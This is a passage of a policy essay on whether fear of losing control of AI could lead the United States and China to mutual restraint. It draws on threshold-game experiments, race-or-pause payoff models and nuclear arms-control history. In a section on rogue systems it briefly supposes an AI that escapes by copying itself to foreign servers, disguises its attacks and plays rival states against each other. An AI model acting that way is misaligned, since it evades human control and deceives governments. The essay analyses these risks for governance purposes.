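Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm it. The prices of the chips explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the nine other players have each bought 15 chips. Buying the last 15 costs the remaining player €6 and saves that player €15, so it would be foolish not to buy them. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, wrote that in such a case nature herself enforces the agreement.

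If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more €1 chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk (1 percent of €15) and another €0.05 from the chip itself. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, although the ten players together gain €2. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the €1 chips to others, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

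When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. On average, groups facing the uncertain threshold proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Students whose groups failed proposed higher targets than those whose groups succeeded, so governments' statements that AI could be catastrophic are weak evidence that they will do much about it.

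People must know the threshold fairly precisely for a chip to be worth buying. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *w* chips wide, a €1 chip is worth €15/*w* + €0.05 to its buyer, which is more than its price only if *w* is below about 16. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the results changed at about that width. Four groups in ten avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160.

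Those students knew the range from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether getting better information later helps players cooperate, using a game much like Milinski's with 240 people in Australia. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Learning the $108 to $132 range improved cooperation, though not reliably, and learning the $84 to $156 range did not.

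Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be, or how careless its developers, before people lose control of it, and experts disagree about the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most under this kind of uncertainty, when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. If these results carry over to AI, an accident would encourage restraint mainly by showing governments how close they were to disaster, and a vague warning might change little.

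Governments can set their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. An agreed limit gives them something to check, but it is less compelling than a known natural threshold, because everybody understands that a model just above the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their threshold for this reason, since one chosen by politicians would not have been credible.

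Restraint can still be worthwhile when the threshold is unknown. Hurlstone and colleagues report that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold at all. Using a mathematical model, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, found that much depends on how quickly the danger falls as people do more about it. If the first few precautions removed most of the risk of losing control, each state might have reason to take them whatever its rival did. Cooperation would be harder if the risk stayed high until every state had done a great deal.

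The experiments may be too pessimistic a guide to the United States and China in one respect, because these are two large powers rather than ten small players. Suppose that one more step of restraint costs a state *c* and reduces every state's expected loss by *b*, including its own. A state will take the step alone if *b* is greater than *c*. With ten states, if *c* is between *b* and 10*b*, everyone would gain from an agreement but nobody will act without one. With two states, that range runs only from *b* to 2*b*. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a related point about a known climate threshold. If a large emitter such as China or the United States is confident that enough others will cut their emissions, it is in its own interest to cut too, because the effort can't succeed without it.

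In another respect, the experiments make cooperation look too easy. No student gained from another's loss, whereas a state that holds back in an AI race may give its rival an advantage. This increases *c*, most of all when the states are hostile and the winner's advantage is large. The students were also strangers playing for small sums, and they couldn't inspect or punish each other, which governments can sometimes do.

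### An invader and a danger of one's own making

Nobody in Reagan's story has any use for the aliens, but dangerous AI would come out of something that both rivals want. This makes it more like pollution than invasion. A factory owner keeps the profit while the neighbours also breathe the smoke, and a state that builds a more powerful model keeps most of the military and economic benefit while everyone else shares the risk of losing control. Allies in a war may also leave the fighting to each other, but an ally who does nothing doesn't make the enemy stronger, whereas a state that builds more powerful models adds to the shared danger.

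An alien invasion would also change how each rival sees the other's weapons. Americans would be glad of every Soviet missile that could hit the aliens. But if the danger is losing control of AI, a more powerful Chinese model would not reassure Washington, because that model might be the one that escapes. Better methods for controlling AI would help both countries, but the systems themselves would remain a threat.

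States can blame each other for a man-made threat, which they can't do for a natural one such as a comet. An American official who worries about AI can easily conclude that the real danger is Chinese AI, and that the United States must therefore win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing on roughly these grounds. Fear of AI can therefore make rivalry worse if each side believes that only the other is careless.

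AI differs from pollution in that a little extra smoke usually does a little extra harm, while a single failed AI project might ruin everyone. States also have more reason to hide their best models than their smoke. But people can stop making a man-made danger, which isn't true of an invader. Reagan and Gorbachev could not have turned back a comet by agreement, but the United States and China could prevent a great deal of dangerous AI development by holding back their own companies.

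### Would a rogue system unite them in time?

A supporter of the shared-threat claim could reply that an escaped AI system would be an outside enemy, as the phrase "new species" suggests, and no longer anybody's tool. On Walt's measures, it might be powerful, present in every country with computers, able to attack and plainly hostile. Washington and Beijing would then have as strong a reason to unite against it as against Reagan's aliens.

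That seems right about governments' motives for cooperating, but they would have no effective way to fight back if people could no longer stop or correct a superintelligence. Stein's condition that a joint effort must be able to help would then fail just when the threat was clearest.

Rival states would have more room to cooperate if a weaker system escaped first. Suppose it had copied itself to servers in several countries but still needed those servers to run. Governments could trace the copies, shut down the machines and warn each other where it might go next. Each would need the others' help, because none could search another's data centres without permission.

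Rival states might not recognise a common enemy quickly. If an American model attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing would have to decide whether the model had escaped or was following orders. Washington might delay explaining what had happened, to protect the company that developed the model or to hide what the model could do. A system capable of planning could also exploit the rivalry by disguising its attacks or offering to help one side against the other.

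If people instead lost control gradually, by handing one function after another to AI systems, there might be no invasion to respond to. By the time the combined effect was obvious, governments might depend too heavily on those systems to switch them off.

Cooperation that succeeded against a weak system wouldn't necessarily last either. The boys at Robbers Cave resumed their quarrel after the first joint task, and wartime allies have often fallen out after winning. If Washington and Beijing contained a rogue system, each would still want the technology that produced it, perhaps more after seeing what it could do. Joint plans for tracing and shutting down such a system would be most useful if they were ready before the first escape, but governments would have to make them while the threat was still hypothetical.

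## When fear of losing control outweighs fear of losing the race

If governments have to agree on restraint before any AI system escapes, their agreement depends on how much they fear an escape. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much fear would be enough. It responds to critics who say a moratorium on superintelligence is hopeless because each state would gain by breaking it. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for such a moratorium in October 2025, so they are hardly neutral, but anyone can check the mathematics.

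### Race or pause

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its victory carries no risk, but the precautions slow it down, as in the Armstrong model.

Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − *W* and a catastrophe at −*C*. *W* is therefore the winner's advantage, and *C* is the cost of losing control. State A's expected payoff is:

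(chance that A wins) × [*s*ᴬ − (1 − *s*ᴬ)*C*] + (chance that B wins) × [*s*ᴮ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ᴮ)*C*]

Here *s* is a state's safety level, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The important new term is *C*, which Armstrong and colleagues in effect set to 0 because they assume a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is technological uncertainty. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state gains 0.15 on its rival.

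Each state then has two thresholds. Above its joint-pause threshold, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above its lone-pause threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. If *L* is its chance of losing when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

Joint pause: *C* = (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

Lone pause: *C* = (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1

Take two equal rivals, so that *L* is ½, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. The joint-pause threshold is 0.777/0.15 × ½ − 1, or about 1.59. The lone-pause threshold is 0.85 × 3.48/0.15 × ½ − 1, or about 8.86. Between the two figures, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. These are A's payoffs at three levels of fear:

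| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Only A races | Both race | Only A pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at *C* = 3 it is a trust dilemma. At *C* = 10, pausing is better for A no matter what B does.

A state needs to be only moderately afraid of losing control to join a pause, but extremely afraid to pause alone, because pausing alone reduces the risk so little. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If A pauses while B races, the chance falls only to about 12 percent, because B wins 82 percent of the time. If B has already paused, A can eliminate that 12 percent risk by pausing too.

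More fear still helps in between, because the states then need less trust in each other to pause. With *C* at 2, A will pause only if it thinks B is at least 79 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 48 percent at *C* = 3 and 20 percent at *C* = 5.

Because *W* is 1 in this example, a *C* of 1.59 means the step from losing to catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as the step from winning to losing. Most people would probably put human extinction well above that ratio. It is less obvious that a government would accept a figure of nearly nine if it believed losing the race would end its own state.

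### Friendlier, luckier and unequal rivals

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. With *W* at 0.7, they fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. Better relations between blocs would therefore make restraint easier, but racing would remain stable between equal rivals unless they were very afraid.

Raising σ has a larger effect. Doubling it to 0.2, with *W* back at 1, lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16. σ measures luck, the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, so raising it makes cutting corners less useful. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always builds it.

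A capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause than the follower. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1, which is two-thirds of the speed that a state gains by racing. The leader will join a mutual pause once *C* passes about 0.39, but the follower will do so only above 2.79. Between those figures, the leader would like a joint pause but the follower won't join, so both race. The leader will pause even if the follower races once *C* passes 4.31, while the follower will pause alone only above 13.42. Both states pause above the leader's threshold of 4.31, though, because the follower does better to pause once the leader has.

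Roussel and colleagues give names to the four situations that can arise. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, each arises at these values of *C*:

| Situation | What is stable | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 2.79 | Below 1.35 |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Never | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never |
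| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 4.31 | Above 3.56 |

Subversion occurs only when the gap is wide. At 0.2, the leader is so likely to win that it can be careful, while the follower has little chance unless it neglects safety. The follower then wins 38 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent. The follower's recklessness causes all of that risk, though it is much lower than the risk in a mutual race.

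Equal rivals can begin to trust each other at a lower level of fear than rivals separated by either gap, but they need far more fear before restraint is certain. If China is closing the gap with the United States, an agreement could therefore become easier to reach but also easier to lose.

### What counts as a pause?

In this model, a mutual pause ends with one of the two states safely building superintelligence, so it is a slow race with every precaution taken. The Future of Life Institute's statement instead called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

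Suppose a state that pauses really stops, so it can't win, and a mutual stop is worth 0.5 to each side. Racing against a stopped rival then guarantees a win and is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so mutual restraint is stable once *C* passes 2.33, which isn't much higher than before. But if a state stops while its rival races, it is certain to lose and the risk stays at 15 percent. Racing is therefore better by 0.425 however large *C* becomes, and Safe Harmony disappears. In this version, fear can make a real moratorium possible but never certain.

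*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a model of this kind. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing happens. If one side builds it, that side either wins or brings doom on everyone. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of doom exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom is. This threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

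That formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that has stopped. The author correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of losing still affects how much trust the states need, though. Suppose that winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the risk of doom is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a state will hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is as bad as doom, that threshold rises to 80 percent.

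These calculations all assume that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might build its own superintelligence later. If each racing state independently had a 15 percent chance of losing control, and either failure ruined both, two racers would face a combined risk of about 28 percent. A state that stopped would cut that risk to 15 percent even if its rival carried on. With a real stop and *W* at 1, it would do better to stop alone once *C* passed about 2.8. The essay's author likewise says, in a reply to a reader, that mutual restraint can become the only stable outcome if a loser's system is also dangerous.

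Whether fear alone can end a race depends on whether a state believes its own restraint would make the world noticeably safer even if the other state kept racing.

### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk as a compromise between surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad, and in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. None of these figures measures how much riskier superintelligence becomes when states race to build it, which is the quantity used in the model. The model also assumes that full precautions remove the danger entirely, and nobody knows how to achieve that.

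The result is sensitive to this number in an odd way, because the model uses it for both the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. For equal rivals with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a risk of 5 percent gives thresholds of 2.93 and 5.16, while a risk of 30 percent gives 0.58 and 21.3. A more dangerous race is thus easier for both sides to call off together but harder for one side to quit alone, because a rival that takes bigger risks is almost sure to win. If the gain in speed stayed at 0.15 while the risk fell to 5 percent, the thresholds would rise to about 6.8 and 32. A government that considers the danger small but the shortcut valuable is therefore very unlikely to pause.

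### A race with an unknown end

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, presents a simpler model. Two identical countries each develop AGI at a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below ½. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, *c*.

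A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but takes on an expected loss of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. An expected loss of 10 then leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a loss of 30 puts them in a trust dilemma, where neither benefits from accelerating if the other is careful.

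Despite the report's title, this is close to what Roussel and colleagues found. When rivals are equal, they give a careful state an 18 percent chance of beating one that races. With that figure and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, mutual caution becomes stable in the RAND model when the catastrophe is about 2.1 times as large as the first mover's advantage. Roussel and colleagues' threshold was 1.59 times.

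The models differ on whether enough fear can make restraint certain. In the RAND model it can't, because both countries suffer *c* in full as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country gets there first. Once its rival is racing, a country can't reduce the danger by holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, without knowing which round will be the last. If each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, a country that accelerates first gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If ordinary AI earns each country the same at either pace, cooperation holds whenever the cost *c* is larger than the gain from accelerating times the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 24 and a cost of 10, it holds as long as that chance is below about 42 percent. In a single round,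 the same numbers would give a prisoner's dilemma.

This weakens the objection that repetition cannot sustain cooperation in a race with a decisive end. The threat can still work if the end is uncertain and the cheated side notices quickly, since a round lasts only as long as the rival takes to respond. But Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI the same in every round, and they admit that it might grow as knowledge accumulates. If it grew quickly, an agreement that had held for years could fail just as AGI came within reach. Root, whose simplest model ended in mutual sabotage, found that adding accumulating existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation. Accumulating risk may therefore counteract the growing temptation to cheat.

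### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reach a trust dilemma through a different argument. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But they argue that anyone who believes both assumptions should not want to race, because a winner would have to survive three dangers.

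The first is war. The United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of attack only if its nuclear-armed rivals didn't understand how important it was, couldn't see how close it was, or thought they could win the race. If they didn't understand its importance, there would be no race to win. A project that needs enormous data centres would be hard to hide. And rivals who expected to win would be so close behind that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because rivals either steal the research and keep pace or fail to steal it and have more reason to attack.

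Even a state that avoided war could lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage over every other army could come only from a sudden leap in AI ability, since rivals would match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control is worse when the system is more powerful.

The last danger is that the winner keeps control of the AI but loses its form of government. Whoever ran the project, whether a company, an official or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also force the developers to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in the system's use. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was meant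 to protect.

This last point gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter their leaders, who might welcome the power if they expect to control the system. The argument about control is also incomplete, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control. A government could believe, without contradiction, that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and obey its makers. It would then have less reason to fear racing, though it would still have to worry about war.

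They also underestimate how much trust is needed. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival will build in this case. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would hold back too.

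Yet Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. Their payoff table supports this. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. (The printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, since as printed each state would hold back whatever its rival did.) With these payoffs, a state will hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

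The table requires so little trust because being cheated there is only slightly worse than a mutual race, whereas in the example it is as bad as extinction. The other two dangers, war and the collapse of democracy, help narrow this gap. If these raised the total danger of racing from 10 to 30 percent, and the government minded them as much as extinction, it would need to be only 70 percent confident that China would not cheat. That requirement is more realistic but still demanding.

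### Is racing in anyone's interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind and change its payoffs in three steps:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
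| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is possible and has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They point out that making AI do what its owner wants would not prevent misuse, preventive war or a gradual loss of control. Racing also makes safety research harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models to help with that research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is not much use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

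They doubt that winning would bring dominance, because a slightly better AI may not be enough to overpower a rival. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Theft and sabotage could also keep rivals close. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull far ahead. But people would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no state would have the advantage.

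The numbers show only the order of preference, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, but that is enough to see how heavily the conclusion depends on the final step. After the first change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. Mutual restraint becomes clearly the best outcome only when the benefits of cooperation are added. A reader who doubts that Washington and Beijing can cooperate therefore has little reason to accept the conclusion.

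This argument could make more use of the danger. The first change lowers only the value of a mutual race, although a state that races alone also neglects safety. If the danger reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, the result would be a trust dilemma without any claim about dominance or cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that holding back makes a rival less likely to. Holding back can then be the better choice even with the original payoffs. If racing is sure to make the rival race too, it is worth 2. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is the better choice whenever that chance is above two-thirds. The main question is then whether the rival is responding to the other side's behaviour or pursuing AGI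 for its own reasons, as some Chinese companies may be.

### When only one side is afraid

All these models assume that both states see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both list this among their limitations, and it is probably the most important one for the United States and China. The thresholds for equal rivals, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, show what happens when the states' estimates of *C* differ and each knows the other's:

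| A's estimate of *C* | B's estimate of *C* | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 3 | Both pause |
| 5 | 1 | Both race |
| 10 | 1 | A pauses, B races |

One very frightened state, A, can be enough to secure a joint pause if the other, B, is moderately worried, because B knows that A will pause regardless and so doesn't have to fear being cheated. But if B is below its joint-pause threshold of 1.59, it won't stop, however frightened A is. A's extreme caution then gives B an 82 percent chance of winning and reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent. Persuading the less worried government is therefore far more useful than frightening the other one further.

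Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about the "unilateralist's curse". If many developers judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger goes ahead first, even if the rest are right. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete at today's frontier, but a pact between two governments would still have to cover any that could.

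States can also agree about the size of the risk but disagree about what would justify taking it. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. In the Roussel model, someone who sincerely believed the slogan would have a *C* of zero or less. According to Katzke and Futerman, the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, thinking it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk an atomic test that might destroy all human life. Measuring AI's abilities could not settle such a disagreement.

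Roussel and colleagues believe fear is growing and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They point to the open letters of 2023, the safety summits and institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but weaker evidence about *C*, which measures how bad a government thinks catastrophe would be compared with losing. The poll covered Americans, not Chinese leaders, and public opinion does not always move governments. Roussel and colleagues also count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of progress, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

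Even if both governments were afraid, each would need to know that the other was. A state that intends to race has good reason to pretend otherwise. With *C* at 1, it gets 0.57 if its rival pauses and 0.28 if its rival races, so it would gain by convincing the rival that both would stop. Speeches about the dangers of AI could therefore reflect either real fear or an attempt to slow a competitor down. A government could show its fear more convincingly by accepting limits that a state planning to race would refuse, such as a cap on its own largest training runs that the other side could check.

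## What the nuclear age shows about fear and agreement

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that rival states both wanted and feared. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that use this precedent to draw lessons about AI. Thomas Greminger, writing for GCSP, is hopeful that hostile powers could contain AI because they have contained nuclear threats before. Whether this inference holds depends on what people feared in each nuclear episode, who believed in the danger, what each side could verify and how much it gave up.

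### The German bomb

The United States ran the first nuclear race against an opponent that had barely started. German chemists discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists had good reason to fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. They couldn't check, and their fear helped to launch the American project. But the German programme did not progress far (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Late in 1944, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having a weapon.

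Joseph Rotblat was the one physicist who left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb. The others carried on and tested their own in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the war with Japan and distrust of the Soviet Union had given the United States other reasons to finish. A race can therefore continue after the belief that started it is disproved, so showing that China isn't racing may not slow American AI developers.

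### The plans of 1946

After Hiroshima, hardly anyone doubted the danger. Many people expected the next major war to wipe out whole cities, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe how proposals that would normally have sounded naive became official American policy. Even James Byrnes, the hawkish Secretary of State, came to support international control after he found that having the bomb did not help him negotiate with Moscow.

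Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. Its proposal, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was that an international authority should own the uranium mines and every dangerous plant. The committee rejected the more obvious plan of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, because if rival nations ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether a legal plant was secretly serving a bomb programme. Under international ownership, a uranium plant in anyone else's hands would be proof of cheating. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

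The difficulty was how to move from an American monopoly to international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report accepted that the monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway, and left much of the order of the steps to negotiation. But it recommended that the international authority take control of raw materials first. It also reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway.

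Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan tougher before presenting it on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. They differed on three main points:

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Order of disarmament** | A working control system first, then the United States gives up its bombs | A ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
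| **Inspection** | Free access for the authority's staff, who would begin by surveying uranium | Little at first, then an offer of permanent inspection bodies in November |
| **Veto** | No state can veto the punishment of violators | The Security Council's permanent members keep their veto |

So each side asked the other to risk being cheated. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets about its resources before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have withdrawn partway through and lost very little. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its only advantage before anyone could check what Moscow was building.

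The quarrel over the veto was louder but probably mattered less. Baruch argued in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time to debate punishment. Delegates applauded, but many privately called the veto clause unrealistic, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically worthless because the only real sanction against a great power was war, with or without a vote.

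Inspection was not the decisive obstacle either. In July Gromyko called its importance greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. By October a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that this position made Moscow look opposed to any control, and on 9 November Stalin approved the offer of permanent inspection bodies. The cables in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that he mainly wanted to look reasonable. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. American leaders were hardly more willing to give up theirs. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, says they saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while their own army demobilised.

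At the end of December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the talks. The number of warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

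In 1946 the danger was real, recent and widely understood, but states still did not reach an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that a rival will never regard a plan as fair if it locks in the other side's lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for an American-led safety regime has the same weakness. Fairer terms might not have saved the 1946 plan, however. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945.

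### From the missile gap to Cuba

In the late 1950s, the United States again raced against a rival that was not actually ahead, this time over a supposed "missile gap." Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. In October 1961, once Washington knew the truth, Kennedy's administration announced that the United States was far ahead.

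In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a laggard this far behind gives up, but Khrushchev gambled. Washington had exposed his bluff, and he had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, so in 1962 he secretly sent shorter-range ones to Cuba. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. Historians disagree about which motive was stronger, but in either case better information about the missile balance did not calm the weaker side.

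American spy planes photographed the missiles in October. Kennedy blockaded the island, and he later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. He didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

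The crisis frightened both men, and two agreements followed within a year. The first, in June 1963, set up the hotline. Urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so the two governments installed a direct teleprinter link. They chose text because speech is easier to misunderstand. The hotline, which did not reduce either side's weapons, is the model for the incident channel that people now propose for AI.

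The second was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was a response to fear of fallout as well as fear of war. Fallout was a shared threat in the strict sense, because radioactive strontium from earlier tests had ended up in milk and children's teeth regardless of which country had set off the bomb.

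Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, but they were stuck on inspection, because a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. Early in 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow would allow three. They never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

That made the treaty possible, but it also let the arms race continue through underground tests. Each country carried out roughly two-thirds of its nuclear tests after 1963. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the next year. Soviet leaders had also concluded from Cuba that they must never again face the United States from a position of weakness. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

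### Stopping everyone else

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Soviet leaders worried most about a West German bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed these fears, ten years after Ireland first proposed a similar agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline and no inspection of their arsenals.

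According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and saw that both would gain by keeping nuclear weapons from other states. Unlike Baruch's plan, the treaty did not require either to give up anything it valued. It has worked fairly well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though the treaty is not the only reason, since many others relied on American or Soviet protection.

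The treaty is therefore an encouraging precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, which would also require little sacrifice from the United States and China. But it is a poor precedent for limiting the AI that these two leading powers build themselves.

### A scare that only one side noticed

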